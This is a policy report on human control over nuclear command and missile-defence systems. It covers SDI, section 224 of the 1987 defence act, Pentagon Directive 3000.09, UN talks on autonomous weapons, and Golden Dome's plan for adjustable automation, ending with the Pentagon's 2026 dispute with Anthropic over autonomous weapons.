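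Perimeter was probably safer against false warnings than launch on warning. None of the four alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none should have met Perimeter's conditions. The system could also reassure a leader that retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. This benefit depends on its sensors not mistaking an accident or an earthquake for an attack, and on leaders switching it on only in a crisis.

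The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it as the "Dead Hand" in a threat to the United States in July 2025, but he revealed nothing about how it works now.

### Promises of human control

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no second person has to agree with the decision. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2017 that people control the system, that "Nothing happens automatically", and that officers must refuse an illegal order (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). The committee's chairman pointed out that nobody can revoke a valid order once it has been given and verified.

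In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections, and it was narrower than the American promise because it did not mention the warnings a leader would base that decision on. A US defence act signed in December 2024 made it policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

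Russia has not made an equivalent public promise about AI. Under its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. The doctrine's conditions for nuclear use include reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border, so the president may decide before the weapons land. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia both voted against it.

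Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their procedures for handling warnings. They could do this without revealing where their sensors are weak, for example by explaining how a launch notice reaches the officers on duty. Norway sent its notice weeks before the 1995 launch, but had no way to know that the radar crew had never received it.

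## The requirement that a human decide to fire

The pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons do not cover the interceptors that would shoot such weapons down. Americans have argued about who should fire the interceptors since the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) set out to build a defence against Soviet missiles. Reagan announced the idea on 23 March 1983, and critics named it "Star Wars". Much of the defence would have fired from orbit at missiles whose engines were still burning, so a person or a machine would have had to decide to fire within a minute or two.

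### Telling the president

In April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the officials behind the plan. They explained that a boost-phase defence might have to start so quickly that computers would make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the Star Wars films, for president, since he would at least always be on line. He asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he would not be making the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said that he hadn't. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, replied that the technology might prevent a president from making one, and Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

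The senators concentrated on the president, but presidents do not approve individual Patriot shots, and the harder problem was whether anyone would have time to decide. Tsongas and another senator asked for early access to a paper on beam weapons in space that the physicist Ashton Carter was writing for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Carter listed command and control among the things a boost-phase defence would need besides its weapons, and his description of the missiles shows why it would be difficult. The boost phase is the earliest stage of an attack, so someone would have to decide before any warhead had exploded and before ground radars could confirm what the satellites reported.

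The Soviet Union could also have eliminated this time by buying missiles that burned out faster. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile about the size of the American MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. Carter prices small missiles designed to face a boost-phase defence, including a version that burned for 50 seconds, at $10 million to $15 million. That was two to three times the MX's cost per warhead, which is expensive but not absurd for a superpower. Even an interceptor fired by a computer would arrive too late to hit a missile with a 50-second burn.

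### Parnas's objection

If computers had to run the battle, people would have to trust the software. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft, joined an SDI panel on computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He explained why in a group of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. His argument was about what engineers can know about a large program before anyone has used it. He did not object to military work in general.

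It starts from a difference between software and most other engineered things. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will almost certainly hold eleven, but one wrong instruction can make a program fail completely in a situation only slightly different from one it handled well. A large program also has far too many possible situations for anyone to test them all, so engineers make such programs reliable by using them, seeing what breaks and repairing it, often for years.

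Parnas argued that nobody could do this for SDI. A realistic test would have needed hundreds of Soviet missiles and decoys of unknown design, nuclear explosions in space, and damage to the defence's own computers while they ran. The first realistic test would have been a war, which would have ended before programmers could repair anything. By the rule used earlier for satellites, it takes 300 realistic trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. SDI would have had no realistic trials before a war.

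He also considered the usual remedies. Mathematical proofs of correctness worked for small programs with exact specifications, but nobody could write an exact specification of a Soviet attack. The artificial intelligence of the time relied on rules of thumb that were harder to trust than ordinary code. His conclusion was narrower than people often report. He allowed that the software might happen to work in an attack, but no one could be confident of that beforehand. The United States would therefore not dare to give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that the defence worked and build more missiles to overcome it.

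### The decentralised reply

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported at the end of 1985 and agreed with part of the criticism. The contractors' designs gave a central system tight control over every sensor and weapon, and treated the software as something to add once the hardware was finished. The panel thought such software might well be impossible to build. It proposed instead that small groups of satellites fight almost independently, exchanging little information with each other, so that engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would behave.

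*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, made a similar case. The software had to collect sensor data, track missiles and warheads, direct the weapons and then work out what the first round had hit. The paper argued that spreading these tasks over many small computers would make them less vulnerable to a single catastrophic failure.

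A defence needs more interceptors if they operate independently. Suppose 100 missiles are rising and 200 interceptors are in range. With perfect coordination, two interceptors go to each missile. If each interceptor instead picks a target at random, the chance that none picks a particular missile is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13 per cent, so about 13 missiles are left untargeted. Reducing that to about five takes 300 interceptors. Simple rules, such as giving each group its own part of the sky, would waste fewer interceptors. The Eastport group accepted this sort of inefficiency because it considered extra weapons easier to obtain than perfect software.

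Parnas objected that the parts still had to share some data, and that testing one part was little help in predicting how they would behave together under attack. Identical copies of a program also contain identical mistakes. If each of 1,000 satellites has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, about 100 fail and the defence is slightly weaker. If a shared error has a 10 per cent chance of disabling them all, the average number of failures is the same, but the defence could fail completely.

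### What later experience bears on

One supporter of SDI, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, had pointed to the American telephone network as proof that engineers could build such a large, distributed and dependable system. On 15 January 1990 a switching computer in AT&T's long-distance network reset itself. The messages it sent as it recovered triggered the same software error in neighbouring switches, which also reset. The resets spread through 114 switches and disrupted long-distance calls for about nine hours. Every switch was running the same faulty update, which AT&T had tested before installing it. AT&T repaired the program after it had failed in use, which was the practice Parnas had described.

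Patriot's history also supports him. The timing error that let a Scud through at Dhahran came from a pattern of use the designers had not expected, and the false track that led to a Navy pilot's death in 2003 appeared in a war, after years of exercises. Starlink is better evidence for the Eastport group, since SpaceX blames none of its reported failures on the software on board. However, SpaceX could improve that software through years of daily use.

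The two sides were also judging the software by different standards. Reagan had spoken of eliminating the threat from nuclear missiles, an aim that almost any large failure would defeat. Commanders still want Patriot despite its fatal mistakes, because stopping most missiles is very useful when each carries a conventional warhead. The standard for a modern defence against a few North Korean missiles is somewhere in between. Parnas's argument is weaker when the aim is more modest, but it still applies to some extent, because even a modest defence in orbit would face its first real attack without having been tested in one.

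A rule that a human must approve each shot protects mainly against wrongful shots, and does little for a defence that fails to work. If the display is accurate, the person can stop the system from firing at a harmless rocket, but they can't make it fire when the software has missed the attack, or correct an interceptor that the software has sent to the wrong place.

### Brilliant Pebbles

SDI took the decentralised idea furthest in Brilliant Pebbles, which Lowell Wood and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory proposed in the late 1980s. Each "pebble" was a small interceptor in its own orbit, with its own sensors and a powerful computer. Wood expected each one to carry enough knowledge of tactics to fight without outside supervision. Plans in 1990 called for about 4,600 pebbles. The plan was scaled down after the Cold War, and the programme ended in 1993 without any pebble in service.

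The pebbles were to attack only after a person had decided that the United States was under attack and that the defence should fight, and commanders on the ground had enabled them. Each pebble's computer would then have chosen which rocket to hit, without human help. Supporters could truthfully say that a human was in control, although opponents were also right that no human would have chosen the targets.

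### A law from 1987

By then Congress had written a rule for such systems. Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), which became law on 4 December 1987, applies to command systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. It bars federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of any such system that would let the defence "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The section is titled "SDI architecture to require human decision making".

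The provision remained law after SDI ended. An official compilation of February 2025 prints it in full, while marking section 222 of the same act as repealed. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code, the official arrangement of federal law, also lists it in a note with no repeal. Congress kept section 224 in December 2024, when it reorganised the law on missile defence and repealed eleven other provisions listed in the same set of notes. Congress had also kept the provision in 2017, when it told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a layer of space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. On paper, then, Congress wants a boost-phase defence in which a person decides when to fire.

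The word "affirmative" probably matters most. An operator who watches and does not press cancel has not made an affirmative decision to fire, so a system that fires unless someone stops it appears to break the rule, except perhaps where an earlier human order counts as that decision. The law therefore seems to require that the interceptor stay in orbit if the operator with 30 seconds to decide is confused or distracted and does nothing.

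Section 224 is narrower than its heading. It covers a missile's flight only until the missile has released its last warheads and decoys. Carter's model missile does this about 650 seconds after launch, following a three-minute boost. The section does not cover the remaining 20 minutes or so, when a person would have more time to decide, or Patriot or Aegis firing at a missile in its last seconds. It restricts what agencies may plan and pay for, and contains no penalty for an officer who uses a system in a way its designers did not intend.

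The requirement also does not define its main phrases. The "appropriate level" could mean the president or a captain on shift. "Initiate the directing" of fire could refer to each shot or to a single order for the whole defence to begin. Brilliant Pebbles would have been legal only under the second reading.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The defence act for 2026, signed in December 2025, added another rule, now section 5516 in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551*. Under it, only federal officers, federal employees or members of the armed forces may decide to engage in "kinetic missile defense activities". That decision includes targeting, launch authorisation and engagement, and the rule covers lasers as well as interceptors.

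Read literally, this goes much further than the 1987 law. A computer is neither an officer nor an employee, so a person would have to carry out even the targeting, in every phase of flight. That would outlaw Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended. The section's heading is about privatised and subscription-based missile defence, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reads the section as a rebuff to SpaceX and other companies that hoped to sell interception as a service. Companies may still supply tracking and data analysis. The sensible reading is that when a military computer acts on an officer's orders, this counts as the officer's own action. If so, the newer law gives some support to the view that an order given in advance is enough.

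The act for 2027 was still before Congress in the summer of 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a comparison of the House and Senate bills, mentions a clause that would repeal dozens of earlier provisions but does not name them, so an old rule such as section 224 could disappear without much debate. However, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the Senate version would require rules on human oversight before the Pentagon develops or fields weapons that use autonomy or AI, and would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

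### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Carter signed the first version in 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defense, nearly three decades after his paper on SDI. The department revised the directive in January 2023.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even under supervision. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Patriot is therefore semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its mode. The directive also defines supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon that fires before its operator can react does not really meet that definition.

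All these weapons have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify a level. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that this was deliberate, because no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. It added that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it by hand. On this view, advance authorisation is a form of human judgement, and it may be the only form available in a fast enough battle.

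The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before full development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, provided they target only objects. Patriot and Aegis fit this description. It also exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming. A satellite that dazzles an approaching weapon's sensor could plausibly qualify.

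A constellation of interceptors that protects a continent is not local defence of a base or ship, so it would have to go through both reviews if it could select its own targets. The reviewers could approve it, so the directive would allow a fully automatic boost-phase defence that section 224 seems to forbid. The law overrides the directive, but engineers on such a programme, including Golden Dome, need to know about both.

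A department can rewrite its own directive, and some members of Congress would like to put similar rules into law. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill borrows many of the directive's definitions. For weapons that use AI to choose, recommend or engage targets, it would make a named commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". That commander would have to be able to limit the targets, area and period of use, and the weapon could not widen those limits without explicit human permission. The weapon would also have to keep records detailed enough for investigators to check who and what had chosen each target.

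Under the bill, an unmanned platform that loses contact may not attack targets, groups or general classes of targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. This matters a great deal in orbit, where an attacker who jammed the link before launching would face no defence unless an operator had selected the targets beforehand. But the wording seems to let an operator select a whole class, such as any missile rising from certain silos. Elsewhere the bill excludes general classes of targets from its definition of a "specific target group", so an order that counts as a human selection under the communications rule would be too broad under that definition.

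Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, so that the operator does not simply approve whatever the system proposes. In the earlier example of a raid with 300 tracks and five operators, each operator would need 300 seconds to give every assigned track five seconds, but has only 120. The group anticipates this problem by excluding time-critical defensive systems and letting commanders waive the rule. That is practical, but the exclusion covers nearly every weapon discussed in this report. Five seconds also leaves little time to do more than check that the display looks normal.

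### The talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Four years into these talks, CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, noticed a widespread belief that human control, especially over pulling the trigger, would remove the risks of autonomy. It thought the talks were too theoretical and turned to records of recent fighting. Cases from air defence suggest that it was right to be sceptical. People aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and in the battery that shot down the Tornado, made the final decision to fire, and in all three cases the aircraft they shot down was no threat to them.

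The talks have since moved towards a broader idea of control. A group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement, with instructions to finish by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to be achieved partly by limiting the types of target and how long, where and how widely a weapon may operate. In effect, this means a person can control a weapon by setting its limits. An advance authorisation would specify the same limits.

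The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The United States, Russia and India have resisted a binding treaty, so the November conference is unlikely to produce one. Many other governments want a treaty and have taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations but can't force the main military powers to join.

Missile interceptors have never been the chief worry in these talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has pressed for a treaty, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest mainly to objects that are military by nature. A nuclear missile in flight clearly fits that description, and nobody is aboard. In the boost phase, however, sensors detect a hot rocket, which could instead be carrying a weather satellite or astronauts. A limit on the type of target therefore depends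 on the machine's ability to recognise that type.

### Whether an order given in advance is a decision to fire

People who accept advance authorisation as a human decision can point out that most military orders already work this way. An officer who tells a gun crew to stop anything that comes through a gap has decided to use force without knowing who will come, and everyone holds that officer responsible. The captain of an Aegis ship who allows automatic fire at fast, low objects from one side has done something similar. Devitt makes a good argument for deciding early, without time pressure. If the law is meant to protect human judgement, a month spent on a rule allows more of it than 30 seconds in front of a screen. Requiring a person to decide in those 30 seconds may mean that they press the button with very little thought.

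On the other side, a decision to fire includes a judgement that this object, now, is an enemy weapon, and nobody can make that judgement before the object exists. An advance order can only say to fire if the object is a missile, and leaves the machine to check whether it is. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria meant them for missiles that home in on radars, but a British Tornado also met them, and a Patriot crew shot it down, killing two men. The crew had a minute in which they could have noticed the mistake, a chance that a fully automatic rule would have removed.

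This objection also has a legal version. A person switches on every automatic weapon at some point, so if that counted as an "affirmative human decision", section 224 would prohibit nothing. The phrase must exclude some systems, and the most obvious candidate is a constellation that is always on and follows a rule somebody approved years earlier.

Many kinds of order fall between approving a single shot and leaving a weapon on for years. The answers in this table come from a plain reading of section 224, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

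| What the person does | What they know at the time | An affirmative decision to fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a standing rule on all year | Nothing about any attack | Hard to defend |
| Switches the defence on for three days in a crisis | Threats and intelligence, but no launch | Arguable |
| Releases the whole defence once a mass launch appears | The number and place of the launches | Probably |
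| Approves each interceptor | The data on that missile | Yes |
| Watches and can cancel | The data on that missile | Only if an earlier order counts |

Releasing the whole defence after a launch is the option closest to what Brilliant Pebbles would have done. It needs one decision for any number of missiles launched together, so it avoids the problem of too many tracks. But the decision takes up seconds of the boost phase, so the defence needs heavier interceptors or more of them. Switching the defence on before any launch avoids this delay, so designers will be tempted to call it a human decision.

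How long the order lasts greatly affects its risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 300 space rockets a year fly within reach of the interceptors and the software mistakes one in a thousand for an attack. If the order is in force all year, the expected number of wrongful shots is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. If it is in force for three days, about two and a half rockets fly in that time, and the chance falls to about a quarter of one per cent. The person who switches it on in a crisis also knows that an attack has become more likely, which someone writing a standing order in advance cannot know.

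That advantage fades if nobody has to renew the order. A commander who switches the defence on during a crisis may be reluctant to switch it off, since an attack the next day would look like their fault, and routine extensions can make a three-day order permanent. Section 224 does not prevent this. Congress could require each order to expire automatically, name the officer who may renew it, and make that officer record why an attack is still likely enough to justify the risk to peaceful rockets.

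## Golden Dome and its plan for adjustable automation

On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, which the Pentagon now calls Golden Dome. The programme's managers want officers to be able to choose how much of the defence runs by itself and to change that setting as a threat grows. Whether an order given in advance counts as a decision to fire would then depend on who changed the setting, when and how.

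Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, describes three main parts of Golden Dome: sensors in space that track missiles worldwide, several kinds of interceptor, and a command system that connects them. The interceptors would include some the armed forces already have. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* mentions Patriot, a land-based version of Aegis, and THAAD, an Army system that reaches higher than Patriot.

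General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the programme. In March 2026 he raised its estimated cost by $10 billion, to $185 billion, to speed up work on the space-based parts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but Guetlein said this did not reflect "what we're building". He has not published the design, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from pricing a different system.

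Trump's order required the shield to include interceptors in orbit. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that 12 companies hold 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop prototypes. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) lists four stages they have to pass: testing a design and its components, building a version that can go into space, showing that it works there, and showing that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. The first stage ended in August 2026, and Guetlein expected every company to continue.

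Golden Dome's leader no longer treats space-based interceptors as certain. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026), he told Congress in April that the Pentagon would not produce them for the boost phase if they proved too expensive or too hard to build in large numbers. The Pentagon requested $1.39 billion for "space-based interceptors" in 2027, but the money would pay for communication links between satellites.

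Guetlein has promised a working defence by the summer of 2028. In September he said this first version would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning an attack on the country's leaders or by a state such as North Korea. The full version would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could largely be the existing ground-based defence, with Patriot and THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington. If so, it might have few or no interceptors in orbit.

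Funding is also uncertain. For 2027 the administration asked for about $17.5 billion but put only $400 million in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. In August, Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reported Guetlein's public appeal for help. On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill that would provide $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The committee's Republican leaders argued that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme, according to Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). The draft is not law, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B,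 Below $59.1B Request* (2026) notes that the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

### The interceptors that exist today

The United States already has 44 ground-based interceptors for use against ICBMs, most of them in silos at Fort Greely in Alaska and the rest in California. They hit warheads coasting through space. US Northern Command is responsible for this defence, and Army National Guard crews in Colorado and Alaska operate it. The detailed rules of engagement are secret, so the public doesn't know how far down the chain of command the authority to launch extends, or who takes over if nobody can reach the general in charge.

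*Command Structure of the Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Weller, 2004), a naval officer's thesis written when the system was new, described the command structure as largely unresolved. Weller expected computers to do much of the work because engagements would be fast and complicated and would produce a lot of information. He recommended a "flattened" chain of command, with fewer levels between the crew and whoever could approve a shot. He also wanted some crews to train on the system while others used it to keep watch. This is efficient, but simulated data could reach a live display, which is how the false alarm of November 1979 began.

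A warhead's long flight through space leaves time for a person to decide whether to fire an interceptor. As an invented example, suppose that radars have a good track 8 minutes after launch, an interceptor needs 12 minutes to reach the warhead, and it must hit within 25 minutes of launch to be useful. The decision time is then 25 − (8 + 12) = 5 minutes. A commander who wants to see whether the first shot missed before firing another has less time, but a human in the loop is still practical against a few missiles.

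Golden Dome would connect this defence to weapons that allow much less time for a decision. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force preparing it for use, told reporters that the armed forces could combine any sensor with the best available shooter across the country. An officer might therefore have minutes to approve one weapon and seconds to approve another against the same attack.

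### From "none to fully automated"

At a missile-defence conference in Alabama on 11 August 2026, Guetlein said he wanted to let operators select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", because a fast-changing battle would outpace people, according to Defense Daily. On 14 September, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, he told another conference that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automatic as the threat accelerated. MeriTalk's coverage of the September speech doesn't mention this remark, but the remark closely matches what he said in August.

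Guetlein also listed what the command system has to do. It combines data from military, commercial and allied sensors, works out what they show, picks the best weapon for each threat, directs the shot and checks the result. He said the programme uses AI mainly to combine the data. These tasks could have separate settings, and mistakes in them have different consequences:

| Task | What automating it gains | What a mistake could do |
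|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | One picture from many sensors | Show a missile that isn't there, or hide a real one |
| Matching weapons to missiles | Speed in a large raid | Send two interceptors at one missile and none at another |
| Approving the shot | The seconds a person would use | Destroy a harmless rocket |
| Checking the result | A quicker second shot | Waste an interceptor, or let a warhead through |

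A commander could automate everything except approval and still have a human in the loop, but that person would rely on what the computer showed, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the British Tornado. Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's civilian deputy, seems to have had this arrangement in mind when she said that AI would help to "rapidly present options to decision-makers". Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* reports that she also expects autonomy to reduce the number of people needed. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD has gone further, calling for an automated network that detects threats and responds within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part.

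An adjustable system could do either, which may be part of its appeal to the Pentagon, but it would still be subject to the law. Using the fully automatic setting against missiles in the boost phase seems to be legal only if choosing that setting counts as the "affirmative human decision" that Congress has required since 1987. That setting would probably also need the senior reviews described in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

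### What the tests examined

The programme tested its command system in December 2025 and again in the summer of 2026. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that one of the programme's first two large tests took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the two tests were designed to check the software and try out new connections between sensors and weapons. They also covered the largest distances the military had used for this purpose. Nine companies are helping to develop the network, and the programme invited others to watch the tests.

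Guetlein called the results successful. That is encouraging for the connections, which have to work at any level of automation. But Gibson describes no false tracks, peaceful rockets or attempts to deceive the system, and does not say whether operators changed the level of automation during a test. Patriot's crews had problems in those conditions.

Gibson promised bigger and more complex tests over the next year and said he wanted to learn where the system fails. Those tests depend on the 2027 budget. In January 2026 Congress also demanded a full plan for flight, ground and cyber tests, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. A useful plan would include tests of switching from one automation setting to another under pressure, and back again.

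### Who changes the setting

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and agree that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows. But they complain that Guetlein has described adjustable automation without saying who adjusts it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system may then engage by itself, which it must refuse, and what it should do with an object that could be either a missile or debris.

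Gopalaswamy and Dant found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon, or for rehearsing and testing those rules. This claim is narrow, because the programme does have contracts for command and control. But software can pass a track to an interceptor before anyone has settled when it may do so. Gopalaswamy and Dant want an independent company to integrate the decision software so that no large contractor owns it. This would benefit contractors that do this kind of work, but it would also make it easier for the government to inspect and change the rules.

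At least two commanders could claim control of the automation slider. The head of Northern Command defends the country, while the head of Space Command, General Stephen Whiting, wants the new systems to fit into his own command network, according to Aerospace America. If one commander controls the interceptors in orbit and the other controls those on the ground, they could choose different settings during the same attack. One of them could make the final decision, or each could control only his own weapons, and either arrangement would work if everyone knew it beforehand.

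When the level of automation is changed matters as much as who changes it. Against a solid-fuel missile, an interceptor in orbit may have to leave within 30 seconds of the first firing solution. An officer who spends a minute getting permission to switch to automatic will be too late to stop the missiles that prompted the request. Someone therefore has to make the change before the missiles are launched, based on intelligence, or the software has to make it. If the software makes it, the decision to switch was in effect made months earlier by the person who wrote the trigger.

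This is a problem for the first version of Golden Dome, because an attack meant to kill a country's leaders works best as a surprise and would probably come while the defence was still on its peacetime setting. Ground-based interceptors might still leave a few minutes for approval if the attacker used ICBMs, but people might have no time to approve a response to a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

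A commander could leave local defences around Washington on a more automatic setting all year. But airliners fly there, and Patriot's record in 2003 shows how dangerous automatic fire is in a busy sky. A better compromise might be to automate the warning and the choice of weapon permanently, but authorise automatic fire only at objects too fast and too high to be aircraft. Firing at cruise missiles would still need human approval.

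Rules against firing would need the same care. They could prevent the system from firing at an announced satellite launch, a single rocket from a spaceport, or anything that only one sensor has detected. Each rule would protect someone, but an attacker could try to exploit it to get through the defence.

Everyone also has to know the current setting. In 2003 a Patriot director apparently set off a fatal launch accidentally because his batteries were in automatic mode. A national system with several settings for each weapon would create many more chances for this kind of misunderstanding. Officers would also need a rule for returning to manual control, such as a time limit on each automatic setting.

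### An illustrative attack

An opponent who has learned what triggers the change can exploit it in two ways. In this invented example, 12 interceptors are within reach of a launch area. Each can launch between 45 and 75 seconds after a missile does, and each destroys its target. A person can approve one shot every ten seconds, so three in that 30-second window. The opponent launches either 12 real missiles, or 12 cheap rockets without warheads followed 100 seconds later by 12 real missiles. No more interceptors come within reach between the two launches.

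| Setting | Real missiles stopped, no trick | Real missiles stopped after 12 empty rockets |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | 3 | 3 |
| Fully automatic | 12 | 0 |
| Automatic, but a person must renew permission after six shots | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, renewing permission takes a minute. That is too slow to release more interceptors against a single wave but fast enough to release them before the second wave.

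The automatic setting is by far the best if the attack is simple. If q is the chance that the attacker sends the empty rockets first, this setting stops 12 × (1 − q) real missiles on average, so it beats the six-shot limit as long as q is below one half. But an opponent who knows the setting would always send the empty rockets first. The six-shot limit then does better, because it stops six real missiles whether or not the empty rockets come first. A person approving each shot can't tell the empty rockets from the real missiles either, so they save interceptors only by being slow.

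Suppose the defence is normally manual and switches itself to automatic when it detects ten or more rockets. An opponent that knows this threshold can launch 12 empty rockets to trigger the switch and use up the interceptors. It can also launch nine real missiles, which keeps the defence on manual, and get six of them through. Keeping the threshold secret would help, but an opponent could learn something about it by launching different numbers of rockets and watching how the defence behaved. Changing the threshold at irregular intervals would make this harder, although the crews would have to keep up with the changes.

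### Whether people are the weak point

Some people in the industry want Golden Dome to start much closer to full automation. Patrick Biltgen, an AI specialist in the defence industry, said in August 2025 that "The human is the weak point in the loop", according to SpaceNews. He thought a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some situations, if engineers had properly verified and validated it. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Golden Dome's command system must make decisions without human input because there is so little time. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that she was thinking of hypersonic salvos and mass attacks.

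Defense One (2025) quotes a more moderate proposal from Wald of Booz Allen, which is competing to build interceptors for the programme. He wants to move the person from in the loop to on the loop and cut a team of about a dozen to "two men in a can". But he also says the software would recommend interceptions. If it only recommends them, somebody must still approve the shot, and that person is in the loop. If it fires unless somebody objects, two people would have to supervise work that about a dozen did before.

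People are indeed the weak point at matching hundreds of interceptors with hundreds of missiles in seconds. They are more useful when something other than a missile meets the criteria for one, if they have the time and information to notice. Biltgen's condition is therefore hard to meet. Engineers can verify that software follows its rules, but Parnas's objection to SDI still applies to any claim that they have validated those rules for a real attack.

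Critics inside the defence world mostly accept some automation. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, argues that risk grows when the people involved become passive and nobody is clearly responsible, and that more autonomy does not by itself increase it. This fits Patriot's history well, and it suggests that the middle settings on Guetlein's dial could be more dangerous than either end in some conditions. An operator who approves every shot knows they are responsible, and commanders who choose full automation know nobody will catch a mistake. When a supervisor can cancel shots but hardly ever needs to, the supervisor and the commanders may each assume that the other is checking.

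*Decisions without deciders*, an essay in The Space Review, objects that software following rules written months earlier can make decisions of national importance before any accountable person can reconstruct them. Detailed records would allow that reconstruction afterwards. If the system shot down a rocket by mistake, the records would show whether the sensor, the rule or the officer who chose the setting was at fault. Without them, a government could hardly convince another country that the shot was an accident.

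Other critics reject the whole programme. *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, calls it expensive, ineffective and destabilising. It notes that the United States has spent about $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades with little success. If that judgement is right, adjusting the automation would make little difference, since faster decisions can't make up for having too few interceptors in range.

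### Missile defence in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, how much a machine may do in those seconds became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports from emails released in court that the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

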